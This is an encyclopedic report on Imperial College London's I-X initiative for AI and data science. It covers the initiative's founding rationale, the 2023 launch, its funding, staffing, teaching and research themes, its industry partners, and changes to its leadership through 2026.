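# I-X at Imperial College London: founding, launch, leadership and organizational structure

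## Why Imperial founded I-X and what form it chose

I-X is Imperial College London's cross-faculty initiative for artificial intelligence (AI), data science and digital technology. Imperial began it in 2021 and based it at the White City Campus in west London, the university's second large campus, which researchers and companies share. Imperial called it Imperial-X in some early documents. Academics from several departments work there with students and company staff, and its remit covers research, teaching and entrepreneurship. I-X is not a department, and its academics keep their places in departments elsewhere in the university.

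### Imperial before I-X

Imperial has three faculties (Engineering, Medicine and Natural Sciences) and a Business School. Imperial's *Further Particulars*, a document for job applicants, counts the Business School as a fourth faculty. Faculties contain departments, such as Computing in Engineering and Mathematics in Natural Sciences. A lecturer normally holds a post in one department, and a student normally takes a degree in one. Imperial also has many research centres and institutes that cross department and faculty boundaries.

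The Provost leads Imperial's academic work under the President, who heads the university. According to Imperial College London's *About the Provost*, this means overseeing research, education and innovation and seeing that resources follow the university's aims. Ian Walmsley, a physicist, became Provost in September 2018 and led the writing of an Academic Strategy. Imperial College London's *Imperial launches new academic strategy* (2019) describes a plan to build on strength in single disciplines by finding opportunities that reach across departments and faculties. I-X became one of the strategy's projects, and Lloyd's *Ian Walmsley to step down as Imperial’s Provost* later listed backing I-X among the things Walmsley had done in the post. I-X therefore had a sponsor with influence over money and planning, which matters because Imperial's AI researchers already had several ways of meeting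 one another.

The oldest of these with a clear date is the Data Science Institute, which opened in April 2014. Guo and Johnson (2014), in *Creating a Chemistry of Sciences with Big Data*, described its job as coordinating data-driven research across disciplines. Smith, in *Global data science hub launches at Imperial College London*, wrote that it would bring Imperial's academics together with outside partners in the fields of healthcare, financial services, climate science and city infrastructure. The institute began as one of Imperial's Global Institutes, a group of university-wide bodies. It has its own researchers and students, and the objectives Imperial College London gives it sound much like those of I-X: cross-disciplinary research, training, work with industry and commercialisation.

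A looser body, the AI Cross-Faculty Network, developed alongside it. Aldo Faisal, a professor of AI and neuroscience, founded the network in about 2017 or 2018, eight years before Imperial College London's early 2026 magazine article *Building the future of AI*. Any academic could join by sending an email. The executive committee met monthly over lunch in the Data Science Institute's boardroom, and anyone who came regularly counted as a committee member, according to Imperial College London's *The Artificial Intelligence Network*. Members elected a speaker, and Faisal was the first. He represented more than 200 academics, according to Imperial College London's *Professor Aldo Faisal*; the magazine article gives a figure of 300 for 2026.

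Imperial College London's *Community* also lists a Machine Learning Initiative with members in every department and a Robotics Forum of 41 laboratories and 44 principal investigators. I-X was therefore not the first body to connect Imperial's AI groups. The network and the forums seem to have lacked floor space, new academic posts and courses of their own. The Data Science Institute had some of these, but it focused on data and was based at South Kensington, the main campus, several miles from the companies at White City. The founders of I-X did not say publicly why they started something new instead of enlarging one of these bodies, so this explanation is inferred from how Imperial describes them. Faisal joined the first I-X board.

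### The founders' case

Three of the founding leaders explained their thinking in *I-X*, an undated Imperial College London feature subtitled "Reimagining the university in an age of rapid innovation". The feature probably belongs to 2021, before the middle of December. It lists the statistician Guy Nason as a Co-Director, one of the three academics who lead I-X's research, education and engagement. An Imperial recruitment notice, whose image file is time-stamped 16 December 2021, instead lists Nick Jones, also of the Department of Mathematics, as a Co-Director.

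Eric Yeatman, an electrical engineer who had co-founded a company and who became the first Chair of the I-X board, favoured a separate entity because he thought letting departments evolve, as Imperial was already doing, was "a very slow process". A separate entity could set aside habits that departments had built up over 50 or 100 years and develop its own culture. Yeatman also doubted that anyone could build businesses on new technology while technology and business people barely dealt with each other, as was then the case.

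Peter Pietzuch, a computer scientist and the Co-Director for research, argued that computing had outgrown a single department because engineering, the natural sciences, medicine and business all now had computational methods, machine learning or advanced statistics at their core. He also argued that industrial partners increasingly wanted their own people to work alongside academics, through shared premises and secondments. Imperial found this hard to arrange for what he called "all sorts of trivial reasons", such as the trouble of getting an outsider a desk or a place in a laboratory.

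Chris Tucci of the Business School, the Co-Director for education, also cited student demand. Courses in computing, AI and business analytics had far more applicants than places, and managers were asking the university where to start with digital technology. He wanted to pool what departments already taught and add courses where there were gaps.

Imperial conceded in the same feature that its academics already collaborated well, and pointed to the papers they wrote across disciplines, with industry and with colleagues abroad. None of the three founders described a project that the departments had blocked. The argument for a new entity therefore rests mostly on Yeatman's judgement about pace, which is plausible but which nobody backed with evidence. Pietzuch's complaint about desks is the most concrete part of the case, but also the easiest to resolve by other means, since it would take only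 a building and someone with the authority to allocate space in it, not a new culture.

Imperial College London's *Intelligence Applied* (2023), a brochure for donors, adds that public funders tend to pay for research within a discipline and companies for work with clear commercial prospects, so early-stage projects between disciplines can go unfunded. Imperial had an interest in making this argument because it was asking for gifts. The argument would apply to any interdisciplinary body, so it does not favour one form of organization over another.

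Yeatman called I-X a "testbed" for different ways of running a university. Tucci said that nobody at I-X claimed to know what the university of the future would look like, and that the idea was to put people together and see what worked. Imperial made a stronger claim on its strategy page, calling I-X "a blueprint for the university of the future", free of institutional and thematic silos. The claim is stronger because a blueprint is supposed to be right, while a testbed can be useful even if it fails. The founders set no measure for judging whether the experiment had worked.

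### A mixed campus

The founders had argued for a separate entity, but the form they chose was only partly separate. I-X would be a "mixed campus", Imperial's phrase for a shared place for people and projects from many departments. Staff and students would remain members of their home departments, and the founders ruled out a new administrative structure like that of a department or an institute. Imperial also promised an environment for virtual collaboration alongside the physical one, an idea that came partly from its experience of teaching online during the Covid-19 pandemic.

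Imperial applied the rule to new staff too. When it advertised up to 13 permanent lectureships for I-X, with a first deadline of 17 January, it told applicants that four of the posts would be in the Department of Mathematics. A year later, new academics spoke at the official launch as members of the departments of Mathematics, Computing, and Electrical and Electronic Engineering. I-X still had a part in choosing them. For a later round, in late 2022, Imperial asked candidates to explain how they would contribute to teaching at I-X, and directed their questions to Tucci or I-X's operations manager.

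Pietzuch expected this form to leave I-X "less constrained" than a department in dealing with companies, so it could design a research programme with a particular partner, add training for students or the company's employees, and house the people involved. Imperial also expected I-X to make it easier to link existing master's courses across departments and to develop new ones quickly.

Other advantages can only be inferred. Academics can join I-X without giving up their posts or their places in their disciplines. Heads of department have less reason to resist, since they lose neither staff nor students. If I-X disappoints, Imperial can shrink it without closing a department.

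The drawbacks are also inferred, though they follow closely from the home-department rule. If a lecturer's post belongs to Mathematics, Mathematics presumably has the larger say in promotion, teaching load and whether to refill the post when its holder leaves. If students belong to home departments, I-X needs those departments, and the university's ordinary procedures, to create or change a degree. Yeatman wanted a culture built from scratch, but the people who were to build it would also still answer to departments with established cultures. Whether that matters depends on how much of their working week they spend at White City and on who decides their careers. Imperial has not published an agreement that divides these powers between I-X and the departments.

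In the 2023 brochure, Imperial told donors that I-X "operates outside conventional university structures". That describes the research teams and the shared space, but not the posts, which are in conventional university departments.

The size of a mixed campus is also hard to measure because its membership has no clear boundary, and I-X cannot count its members from the payroll as a department can. In a recruitment notice from about December 2021, Imperial expected I-X to bring together around 500 researchers. At the official launch the figure was over 300, and according to the brochure from the same month, 100 academics were taking part in more than 30 research initiatives. These numbers need not conflict, because academics are only some of a university's researchers, and counting those who take part in a project is narrower than counting those who could.

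### What the founders promised

The feature contains five promises specific enough to check later. Imperial restated most of them around the official launch, in the brochure and in Wilson and Gallagher's news report, *New I-X initiative launched to tackle global challenges with AI and data*, but changed some of the wording.

| Promise | As first made, probably in 2021 | Around the launch, February 2023 |
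|---|---|---|
| Research "moonshots", meaning projects with very ambitious goals | Results within five to ten years, from academic teams working with companies and non-profit labs | The same aim, again within five to ten years |
| "Mini-Masters" | Short courses at master's level that Imperial could create and retire quickly, open to staff of partner companies | "New flexible Master's programmes" |
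| PhDs designed to end in start-ups | A "Startupship" programme with industrial support | "New industry-integrated PhDs"; startupships appear among the things donors could support |
| Data science apprenticeships | A scheme to engage the public and local communities in London | Still an aim |
| Industry on site | Company staff working beside academics, with secondments and jointly designed programmes | Imperial describes shared work as under way at White City |

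The Startupship was the most original of the five. Imperial students were already good at starting companies, and their teams had won three of the four awards in the Mayor of London's entrepreneur competition in 2020. But the university thought this happened more by "happy accident" than by design. Yeatman worried that a talented person in a field such as machine learning for medicine could easily get a well-paid job, and would not give that up for three or four years of doctoral study with only a chance of a company at the end. A Startupship would plan for a company from the first day. Students would take courses in entrepreneurship, and their milestones would include a business plan as well as the technology. In the feature, Imperial wrote that I-X "will deliver" this programme. By February 2023 it was telling donors that philanthropy "can also support" it, which suggests that Imperial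 had not yet found all the money.

The moonshots are hard to check because the possible programmes named in the feature are fields of research, and almost any competent group will make some progress in a field within ten years. They include machine learning systems with scientific laws built into them, better healthcare through data and AI, and hybrid meetings. The deadline is also loose. Five to ten years from 2021 is 2026 to 2031, but Imperial repeated the same span in 2023 without giving a starting date, and counting from the official launch gives 2028 to 2033.

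### The 2021 start and the 2023 launch

Imperial has given different launch dates for I-X. It states on the strategy page that I-X launched in March 2021, but does not link that date to any event. About nine months later, it described I-X in the recruitment notice as "launching in early 2022". The official launch took place in February 2023.

Imperial probably started the project in March 2021. Alice Gast was then President, and later gave her eighth and last address in that office, *Acting courageously*. Her successor, Hugh Brady, presided over the launch. By then I-X had new staff, a space at White City that had opened in May 2022, and at least one outside partner. Imperial College London's *Imperial's I-X to work with RAF for enhanced defence and security* (2023), published on 31 January, reports an agreement with the Royal Air Force in which I-X led for the university.

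The launch took place on 21 February 2023. Imperial College London's *Important previous events* gives that date, with a time of 17:30 to 18:30, and a news report published the same day quotes Yeatman on "today's launch" (Imperial College London, 2023). The events list places the launch at the Royal College of Music in South Kensington, but it gives that address for most of its entries. Wilson and Gallagher place it at White City, which is more likely to be right.

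Brady hosted the event, which Imperial streamed on YouTube, and gave the welcome. The programme in Imperial College London's *I-X launch* then lists a keynote at 17:40, "AI-X and Gen Alpha", by Maja Pantic, Imperial's Professor of Affective and Behavioural Computing, who also led AI research at the technology company Meta. Faculty members then introduced I-X. Yeatman closed the hour by announcing a new Centre for AI in Science within I-X, supported by Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. The centre would host postdoctoral fellows learning AI methods to use in other sciences.

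## How I-X got its money, space, staff and programmes

Imperial started I-X with its own money, then sought more from donors, companies and the Schmidt philanthropies. By 2026 I-X had two working floors at White City, academics in joint posts with a dozen departments, and several groups of research fellows. The new kinds of teaching its founders had promised came more slowly, and some have not started.

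### The £29 million and the Schmidt fellowships

In its February 2023 brochure for donors, Imperial College London put its own "initial investment" in I-X at £29 million. The online version of the appeal, *Applying expertise in AI and data science to solve global challenges*, gives the same figure. Imperial has not published a breakdown of the money, the date it was approved or the number of years it had to last.

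By the time of the brochure, Imperial had opened the White City space and hired eleven academics, so it probably spent some of the money on both. It is unclear whether the £29 million includes salaries, which matters because a permanent lectureship can commit a university for decades. Once an initial investment runs out, someone else has to pay, most likely the home department.

Imperial told donors that gifts would let I-X go beyond what core funding allowed. It invited them to pay for professorships, lectureships, studentships and research facilities, and for an I-X Discoveries Fund that would give seed money to projects at too early a stage for ordinary funders. Imperial wrote in its brochure that it "will create" this fund with donors' support, and on its web page that it is "creating" it. There is no public record of an award from a fund of that name.

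The largest outside commitment seems to be the Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship. Wilson and Gallagher reported at the launch that it would fund up to twenty fellows at Imperial each year for up to six years. That means at most 120 people if twenty refers to new appointments each year, but a good deal fewer if it refers to fellows in post at any one time.

Recruitment began before Yeatman announced the I-X Centre for AI in Science in February 2023. Black British Academics, whose website advertises university jobs, posted a notice about the centre and its fellowships on 14 November 2022. Imperial College London was seeking 11 new fellows in artificial intelligence in August 2023, and in July 2024 it announced that it would recruit 16. These were probably rounds of the same programme.

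Most of the fellows are scientists who use AI in another subject. Those in post in 2026 work on subjects including string theory, cancer evolution, solar energy and brain injury. The centre's smaller awards have the same purpose. For a 2026 round, Imperial defined AI broadly, including robotics and Bayesian inference (a way of updating estimates as data come in), but excluded clinical medicine and "generic AI with general application".

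That round offered permanent academics across Imperial up to £3,000 for an event, and up to £10,000 for turning their research towards AI or laboratory automation. The winners came from Bioengineering, Brain Sciences, Chemistry, Aeronautics and Life Sciences. The centre therefore now makes small grants across the university as well as hosting its own fellows.

I-X has also added two kinds of fellowship. In mid-2025 I-X (2025) advertised up to six independent four-year fellowships, supported by Imperial and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy that now provides the centre's core funding. *Global minds, AI tools, real‑world impact* (Vasaya) reported that eight Global Faculty Fellows arrived in 2026. They are established scientists from Brazil, Ghana, India and Malaysia, working on subjects such as tiger conservation and flash floods. They spend a year at Imperial learning AI methods, then a second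 year at their own institutions, where the grant frees them from teaching.

### Two floors at the I-HUB

I-X occupies two floors of the Translation and Innovation Hub (I-HUB), a White City building that Imperial College London shares with companies. Imperial opened the 27,000-square-foot space (about 2,500 square metres) in May 2022. Most of it was planned as open workspace where academics and company researchers could sit together. Imperial was also equipping a suite for research on people working with robots and a mock home, called a "digital living lab", for studying how people use technology.

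In late 2023 Nick Jones said I-X had "a growing space", but Imperial has not published a larger floor area since. Any large expansion would have to be in the planned Academic Building. Its main contractor is due on site in early 2027, according to Imperial's *Plans for a new Academic Building approved*.

### Joint posts

Eleven new academics joined I-X in 2022, and Imperial planned to hire eight more in 2023. Jones later spoke of "nearly 50 new faculty members and independent fellows", together with their teams, in Imperial's announcement *Professor Sophia Yaliraki appointed as new I-X Co-Director*. He was stepping down as Co-Director but would continue to run the Centre for AI in Science. The announcement is undated, but its number in Imperial's news series puts it between August and late November 2023.

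If Imperial filled all eight posts for 2023, it had 19 new academics, and the other 30 or so people were fellows. This affects how long the growth lasts, because fellowships run for fixed terms and the six years of Schmidt funding announced at the launch would end around 2028 or 2029 unless the funder renews it.

The government made a smaller contribution. According to Imperial College London's *Professor Peter Pietzuch awarded the government AI Futures Grant*, the Department for Business and Trade gave £100,000 to help pay the visa, travel and other moving costs of researchers joining I-X academics' groups from abroad. Each recruit could claim up to £10,000, so the grant would cover ten people at the full rate.

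An academic hired for I-X also holds a post in a home department, as the founders intended, and appears on the staff lists of both I-X and the department. Eleonora Giunchiglia, for example, is a Lecturer in Electrical and Electronic Engineering. Sarab Sethi, who works on acoustics and biodiversity, is a Lecturer in AI and machine learning in Life Sciences. Islem Rekik is in Computing, and Imperial College London's *Welcome to new academics* introduces her to that department as a Senior Lecturer "at Imperial-X".

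Research students also belong to both a department and I-X. In social media posts, I-X (2025) described Maria Stoica, who studies the reliability of neural networks, as a PhD student at the Department of Computing and I-X. When Felipe Tobar of Mathematics wanted PhD students in December 2024, I-X directed applicants to two Centres for Doctoral Training, which run PhD programmes for groups of students. I-X gave Tobar publicity and colleagues, but other bodies handled PhD admissions.

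On its staff page, Imperial College London's *Our People*, Imperial sorts the members of I-X into overlapping categories. It does not define them, but their meaning is fairly clear from who is in each:

- **Academics** have a home department beside their names and the closest tie to I-X. They include founders such as Pietzuch and Tucci as well as new recruits.
- **Fellows** hold research fellowships, most of them with Schmidt money.
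- **Affiliates** are mainly other Imperial researchers. I-X runs an Affiliate Scheme that any of the university's research staff can apply to join.
- **Research Initiatives** covers academics who take part in an I-X project or centre, usually without a joint post.

The page also has labels for the board, the operations team and women in AI. Nearly half of the 27 people in the academics category in 2026 come from the two departments where one would expect to find AI researchers, Computing (seven) and Mathematics (six). The other 14 are spread over ten departments, and only one, Brendan Delaney of Surgery and Cancer, is in the Faculty of Medicine.

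### How large is I-X?

Published figures for I-X fall from over 300 researchers at the launch to over 200 in 2026, but they probably do not count the same group of people. Wilson and Gallagher wrote that I-X "brings together" over 300 researchers, but in the invitation to the launch Imperial College London described it as building on the expertise of more than 300 academic and research staff "across the university". In the brochure, 300 is the number of academics at Imperial who work on AI and related fields, whether or not they are involved in I-X. Imperial College London's *Programme Specification (2025-26)* (2025), the official description of the I-X master's degree, still used the figure in that sense in May 2025. The 300 therefore look like the pool I-X could draw from.

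Imperial College London gives an even higher number on a page about White City, where it describes I-X as taking over two floors of the I-HUB and bringing together more than 500 researchers. Five hundred people would have had 54 square feet each, including corridors and laboratories, so the number is very unlikely to count only people with desks there.

The 2026 figure of over 200 researchers refers to a community, which is closer to a membership than a staff. Even so, the staff page lists only about 125 people, including some administrators and board members. The rest of the 200 may be PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in the academics' groups, whom Imperial mentions as users of the space but mostly does not name.

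The number of departments was 19 in September 2024, according to the University of Glasgow's *Professor Eric Yeatman appointed as Head of College of Science & Engineering* (2024), and 20 on the 2026 staff page. Imperial College London's *Our Research* still repeats, almost word for word, the brochure's count of 100 academics in over 30 research initiatives. Nobody seems to have revised that sentence since 2023, so it is no guide to later years. These figures don't show that I-X has shrunk or that its permanent staff has grown steadily.

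### Research themes and the place of AI safety

I-X labels its research by area of application and by kind of AI research. The areas of application are health, life, planet, economy, resilience, science and space. The kinds of AI research are explainable, safe and robust AI; humans, robots and AI; sensing; quantum computing; and the systems and infrastructure that AI runs on. An academic can have several labels. For example, Hamed Haddadi of Computing, who works on privacy and security, has four.

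The initiatives under these headings vary widely in size and independence. They include a project to map space debris, a method for calculating the carbon emissions of consumer goods, and a radar research collaboration with a researcher at the defence company Saab. Imperial College London also lists a doctoral training centre in statistics and machine learning that it shares with the University of Oxford. The centre has its own funding from EPSRC, the public funder of engineering and physical science research. I-X brings bodies of this kind together, but it did not necessarily create or fund them.

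AI safety comes mainly under "Explainable, safe & Robust AI". Explainable here means that people can find out why a system reached a result, and robust means that it keeps working when conditions change. Four of the 27 core academics have this label:

- Alessio Lomuscio, Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence, works on verification, which means checking by mathematical methods whether an AI system can break a stated requirement.
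- Alessandra Russo, Professor in Applied Computational Logic, works on machine learning whose results people can understand.
- Eleonora Giunchiglia works on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules.
- Andrew Duncan, a statistician, works on measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are.

Russo also leads a wider project on AI for high-stakes uses such as healthcare, policing and defence. Imperial College London's *Intelligible AI (IAI)* describes its aim as systems that people can understand and trust. A separate Centre for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence studies how systems can explain themselves to users, partly through conversation. Philippa Gardner, a computer scientist, leads the SaSSy Initiative on safe and secure software, which relies on precise specification, testing and proof. Safe AI is one of its four themes.

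Safety at I-X mostly means making a particular system reliable enough for a particular job. Imperial does not present this work as research on keeping control of very capable general-purpose AI, now the main worry of many people in AI safety. Methods for verifying and explaining AI could help with that problem, but the Centre for AI in Science is unlikely to fund such research because its remit excludes general AI.

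### What became of the teaching plans

I-X's main teaching programme is the MSc in Artificial Intelligence Applications and Innovation, which began in October 2024. The one-year, full-time degree combines AI with business. According to the programme specification, half of the 90 credits come from a summer project or an internship. Students also take six optional modules, a compulsory module called "Responsible AI: Ethics at Work", and a group project in which they build AI software and write a business case for it. They can present the idea to venture capitalists, according to Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence Applications and Innovation*.

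I-X delivers the degree with Computing, Mathematics, Electrical and Electronic Engineering, and the Business School, but it formally belongs to Electrical and Electronic Engineering. The programme lead, Sen Wang, is an I-X academic with that home department, and most of the module codes are also the department's. In teaching, the mixed campus works by letting I-X shape a degree and help choose its students while a department owns it.

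Tucci had wanted to pool courses that departments already taught and fill the gaps. The MSc is closer to a new course. Imperial told students entering in 2025 that all but one of their modules were reserved for them.

The MSc is also very different from the short "Mini-Masters" that the founders had planned to open to company staff. It has one intake a year and no part-time route, and nobody can enrol just for the shorter certificate or diploma. Executive courses taught by I-X academics may suit company staff better, but they are not master's courses.

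The Startupship does not appear to have started. The "PhD Startupships" section of Imperial College London's *Our Education* contains only a line promising more information soon, and I-X has not named a student on such a programme. Imperial College London's White City page mentions start-ups that have "grown out of this work", but one of the two examples is Magic Pony, an image-processing company that Twitter bought in 2016, five years before I-X began.

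There is even less evidence of the data science apprenticeships. I-X does not list them among its courses, and there is no public record of an apprentice.

### Moonshots on £5,000

The founders' term "moonshots" is now the name of a seed-funding scheme. In the first round, I-X chose six projects, each with up to £5,000 and up to six months to run, according to Imperial College London's *I-X Supports Early-Career Research through Moonshot Seed Funding*. Each had to have a junior researcher as a co-leader. The projects included a cheap acoustic sensor for monitoring wildlife and an underwater inspection robot. Another project, on safety, aimed to keep reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, within strict limits in tasks like managing the glucose levels of people with diabetes.

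I-X announced a second round of seven projects in April 2025, this time also funded by the Centre for AI in Science. Imperial College London's *I-X Boosts Early Career Research with Second Round of Moonshot Funding* lists work on detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Other projects dealt with robots that inspect pipes, automated chemistry, and a conversational system that helps people report symptoms on behalf of those who cannot, with pets as the test case.

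The first round cost at most £30,000, about a thousandth of Imperial's initial investment. That is a sensible amount for a prototype or an intern, and I-X says openly that the grants are small and meant to start collaborations. They are not moonshots in the founders' sense, though a larger project that justifies the name may yet grow out of one of them.

### The Royal Air Force, Flawless AI and Fetch.ai

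In January 2023, Imperial College London and the Royal Air Force (RAF) agreed a memorandum of understanding, a statement that both sides intend to work together. It was meant to support a Centre for Defence Communications and Information Technology within I-X, led by Kin Leung of Imperial and Patrick Baker of the RAF. Imperial did not announce a sum of money with the agreement. The centre's subjects include AI, wireless communications and quantum computing, and its aims include finding civilian uses for its work. I-X still lists the centre among its research initiatives, but the listing describes only its aims and gives no results.

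Imperial set up I-X Business Partners, a membership scheme for companies. Flawless AI, which alters actors' lip movements on film to match dubbed speech, became the first official member in August 2023 (Pegler, *Flawless AI joins I-X Business Partners in Inaugural Cohort*). Fetch.ai, a Cambridge company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks such as booking a flight), followed in November. According to Silverman's *Imperial AI initiative I-X to collaborate with Fetch.ai on ‘new AI economy’*, the company would get access to students through hackathons and MSc projects, and was discussing consultancy work with academics.

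About a year later I-X agreed to host a Fetch.ai Innovation Lab at White City. Mike Jones, in *New Innovation Lab launched with industry partner Fetch.ai in White City*, described plans for a start-up accelerator, internships, and a club for people building applications with the company's agents. Fetch.ai committed $10 million in total to its labs in San Francisco, India and London, to support projects built on its technology.

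In December 2024 I-X reported on a hackathon in which participants used Fetch.ai's software to tackle vaccine hesitancy. In March 2025 it announced that a student, Mary-Brenda Akoda, had won a grant of computing power from the lab for research on faster MRI scans.

This is the closest I-X has publicly come to the founders' vision of company staff working beside academics. The scheme still offers partners hot desks and up to three I-X Fellow positions for their scientists and engineers, but Imperial College London's *Industry Engagement* now shows only one partner, Fetch.ai.

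## Who has led I-X and how its leadership is arranged

I-X has had a Chair, a board and three Co-Directors, all with other posts at Imperial. It does not appear to have ever had a full-time academic head. The Co-Directors oversee research, education, and engagement with companies, government and the public. The first Chair, Eric Yeatman, left for the University of Glasgow in January 2025, and Imperial has not publicly named a successor.

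### The founding team

*Reimagining the university in an age of rapid innovation*, the Imperial College London feature in which the founders made their case, lists eight leaders. Yeatman was Chair. Peter Pietzuch was Co-Director for research, Christopher Tucci for education and Guy Nason for engagement. The other board members were Deborah Ashby, Aldo Faisal, Simon Hepworth and Mark Kennedy.

Yeatman had worked at Imperial since 1989 and had headed the Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering since 2015. His research is on very small devices, such as sensors, power sources for wireless equipment and robots for medicine. According to Imperial College London's *Professor Eric Yeatman*, he also co-founded Microsaic Systems, a maker of miniature chemical analysers, chaired it from 2004 to 2013 and was its chief executive for most of 2012.

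Pietzuch leads a group in the Department of Computing that designs secure software for handling large amounts of data. Tucci is Professor of Digital Strategy and Innovation at the Business School. Nason holds a chair in statistics in the Department of Mathematics and had advised the government on how technology could contribute to "levelling up", its policy of reducing regional inequality.

Of the other four, Ashby is a medical statistician from the School of Public Health who works on clinical trials. Faisal belongs to both Bioengineering and Computing, and brought ties to the AI network he had founded. Kennedy is from the Business School, and Hepworth came from Enterprise, Imperial's office for working with companies and commercialising research.

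The board therefore had at least one member from each of the three faculties, the Business School and the enterprise office. This mattered because I-X depended on departments for its posts and degrees, and on the enterprise office for at least some of its dealings with companies. But Engineering and the Business School had five of the eight members between them, while Medicine and Natural Sciences had one each.

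Nobody on the board came from a company, even though the founders wanted industry to help design research and courses. Half its members were the Chair and the Co-Directors, so it was not separate from the people in charge. Imperial has called it an executive board, which suggests that it made decisions as well as giving advice. Imperial has not published the board's powers, how its members are chosen or how long they serve.

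### Whom does I-X answer to?

I-X probably answers to the Provost, though no public document sets out its reporting line. Imperial College London lists I-X among the projects of Provost Ian Walmsley's Academic Strategy, and Walmsley was the senior officer who spoke for I-X in its early publicity. The recruitment notice of about December 2021 and the donors' brochure of February 2023 carry an identical statement from him.

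Imperial College London's July 2025 organization chart, *Leadership and Organisation of the University*, does not include I-X. This proves little, because the chart also leaves out the Data Science Institute. But the chart helps show why the Provost is the likeliest candidate. The departments on the I-X board come under four different deans, including the Dean of the Business School, and Enterprise comes under the Vice-Provost for research and enterprise. The Provost is probably the most junior officer with authority over all of them.

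Imperial has published terms for some other part-time posts, but not equivalent ones for the Chair or Co-Directors of I-X. Imperial College London's *Head of the Department of Computing*, a set of notices about senior appointments, announced two Academic Co-Directors for Imperial Global India, the university's hub for work with India. They would serve for three years from March 2025, spend a fifth of full-time hours on the job and report to a vice-president. Similar terms for I-X may well exist inside the university, but outsiders can't tell how many days a week anyone is supposed to spend leading it.

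### Changes since 2021

Pietzuch and Tucci have kept their posts since the founding. All the known changes concern engagement and the Chair.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Probably 2021 | Yeatman is Chair, with Pietzuch, Tucci and Nason as Co-Directors |
| By about mid-December 2021 | Nick Jones, a mathematician, has replaced Nason as a Co-Director |
| February 2023 | Wilson and Gallagher name Yeatman, Pietzuch, Tucci and Jones as leaders at the official launch |
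| Between August and late November 2023 | Sophia Yaliraki, a theoretical chemist, succeeds Jones as Co-Director for engagement |
| 25 September 2024 | The University of Glasgow announces Yeatman's appointment |
| 6 January 2025 | Yeatman's start date at Glasgow |
| February 2026 | Imperial College London's staff page calls Yeatman "Co-Founder and Former Chair" but still includes him on the board |
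| July 2026 | Imperial College London's staff page lists Pietzuch, Tucci and Yaliraki as Co-Directors, no longer has Yeatman on the board, and names no Chair |

Nason was Co-Director for at most about nine months, counting from March 2021. Imperial does not seem to have explained the change. Jones then held the post for roughly two years. When he handed responsibility for engagement to Yaliraki, he kept his seat on the board and his role at the Centre for AI in Science.

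Yaliraki was Deputy Head of the Department of Chemistry and had already built DigiFAB, an interdisciplinary institute for designing and making molecules with digital methods. She had also led development of a master's degree in digital chemistry. In Imperial College London's announcement, she said she wanted to encourage international partnerships and contact with I-X's neighbours in White City. About a year later, she spoke for I-X when it agreed to host the Fetch.ai lab.

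Nason, Jones and Yaliraki all come from the Faculty of Natural Sciences. The three Co-Directors have therefore always included one each from Engineering, Natural Sciences and the Business School, and never one from Medicine. This split may be a coincidence, since no published rule requires it.

### Who followed Yeatman?

Yeatman went to Glasgow as a Vice-Principal and Head of the College of Science and Engineering. Glasgow described him as "the founder and leader of I-X". Imperial has usually credited others too, calling him a co-founder and, on its strategy page, naming him and the three original Co-Directors together as I-X's leaders. It is therefore unclear how much authority the Chair had over the Co-Directors, or whether he mainly ran the board and represented I-X to the rest of the university.

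Yeatman's departure left two posts to fill. Imperial chose Tim Green, his deputy in the department, as Head of Electrical and Electronic Engineering for five years from 1 January 2025. Yeatman was due to start at Glasgow five days later. The notice of Green's appointment does not mention I-X.

No public page appears to name a new Chair of I-X. As of November 2026, Imperial College London's *Senior leadership* and *Academic Lead for Education Data and Learning Analytics* do not list one among their senior appointments. This is only weak evidence that the post is empty, because Imperial might announce a Chair elsewhere. It announced Yaliraki's appointment in a Faculty of Engineering news story.

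The staff page is better evidence, but it needs careful reading because Imperial often leaves old titles online. The strategy page still lists Nason as one of I-X's leaders, and in July 2026 Yeatman's Imperial profile still listed him as Chair of the board. That profile is plainly old, since it credits him with more than 250 papers and patents, while Glasgow counted more than 350 in 2024.

But Imperial did edit the staff page between February and July 2026, adding the new Global Faculty Fellows, removing the PhD students and moving Yeatman from the academics and the board to the affiliates. If I-X had had a new Chair by then, whoever made these changes would probably have added the title. It is therefore more likely that the post was vacant, or that Imperial had stopped using it, than that a Chair was left off the page. There is no public sign of which it was, or of a change since July.

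The rest of the board has hardly changed. Seven of the eight founding members are on the 2026 list, with three additions.

| Part of Imperial | Founding board | Board on the July 2026 staff page |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Yeatman, Pietzuch, Faisal | Pietzuch, Faisal |
| Natural Sciences | Nason | Nason, Jones, Yaliraki |
| Medicine | Ashby | Ashby |
| Business School | Tucci, Kennedy | Tucci, Kennedy |
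| Enterprise office | Hepworth | Hepworth |
| Not given on the page | None | Rossella Arcucci |

Arcucci is a lecturer who works on machine learning and on combining computer models with measurements. Natural Sciences has gained most, because Nason and Jones both stayed on the board after giving up the engagement post. The board still has nobody from outside Imperial. Some of the ten may have stopped attending, since Yeatman stayed on the list for over a year after he was due to start at Glasgow.

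In February the staff page still listed Anna Radomska as Head of Operations, the post she had held when the Fetch.ai lab opened. In July it listed nobody in that role, and the communications and events manager was no longer listed either. Most of the remaining support staff worked on the fellowships, the Centre for AI in Science or the master's degree. Only one, a coordinator for operations, infrastructure and administration, had a title that seems to cover I-X as a whole. Imperial may have been recruiting, but in mid-2026 an outsider could not identify a Chair or a head of operations at I-X.

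### Leading I-X alongside another job

Imperial has not explained why it divided the leadership among people with other jobs, so this is analysis. The main advantage is that leaders with influence in a department can help I-X get what it needs from that department. Yeatman, for example, still headed Electrical and Electronic Engineering when I-X's master's degree began there in October 2024. Nobody has said that he arranged this, but as both Chair and head of the department, he was surely well placed to get its agreement.

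Ashby's position gives I-X a similar connection to the Faculty of Medicine, where it has few academics of its own. She was on the founding board as a member of the School of Public Health. The 2026 page lists her as Dean of the Faculty of Medicine, so I-X has a dean on its board if that is up to date.

Shared appointments also need cooperation between I-X and a department. Pegler reported in *Prof Jon Crowcroft appointed Visiting Professor of I-X & Department of Computing* that the Cambridge computer scientist would join both from October 2023. Yeatman welcomed him on behalf of I-X, and Michael Huth, then Head of Computing, did so for the department. Pietzuch belongs to both, so he could presumably have helped arrange such an appointment more easily than an outsider.

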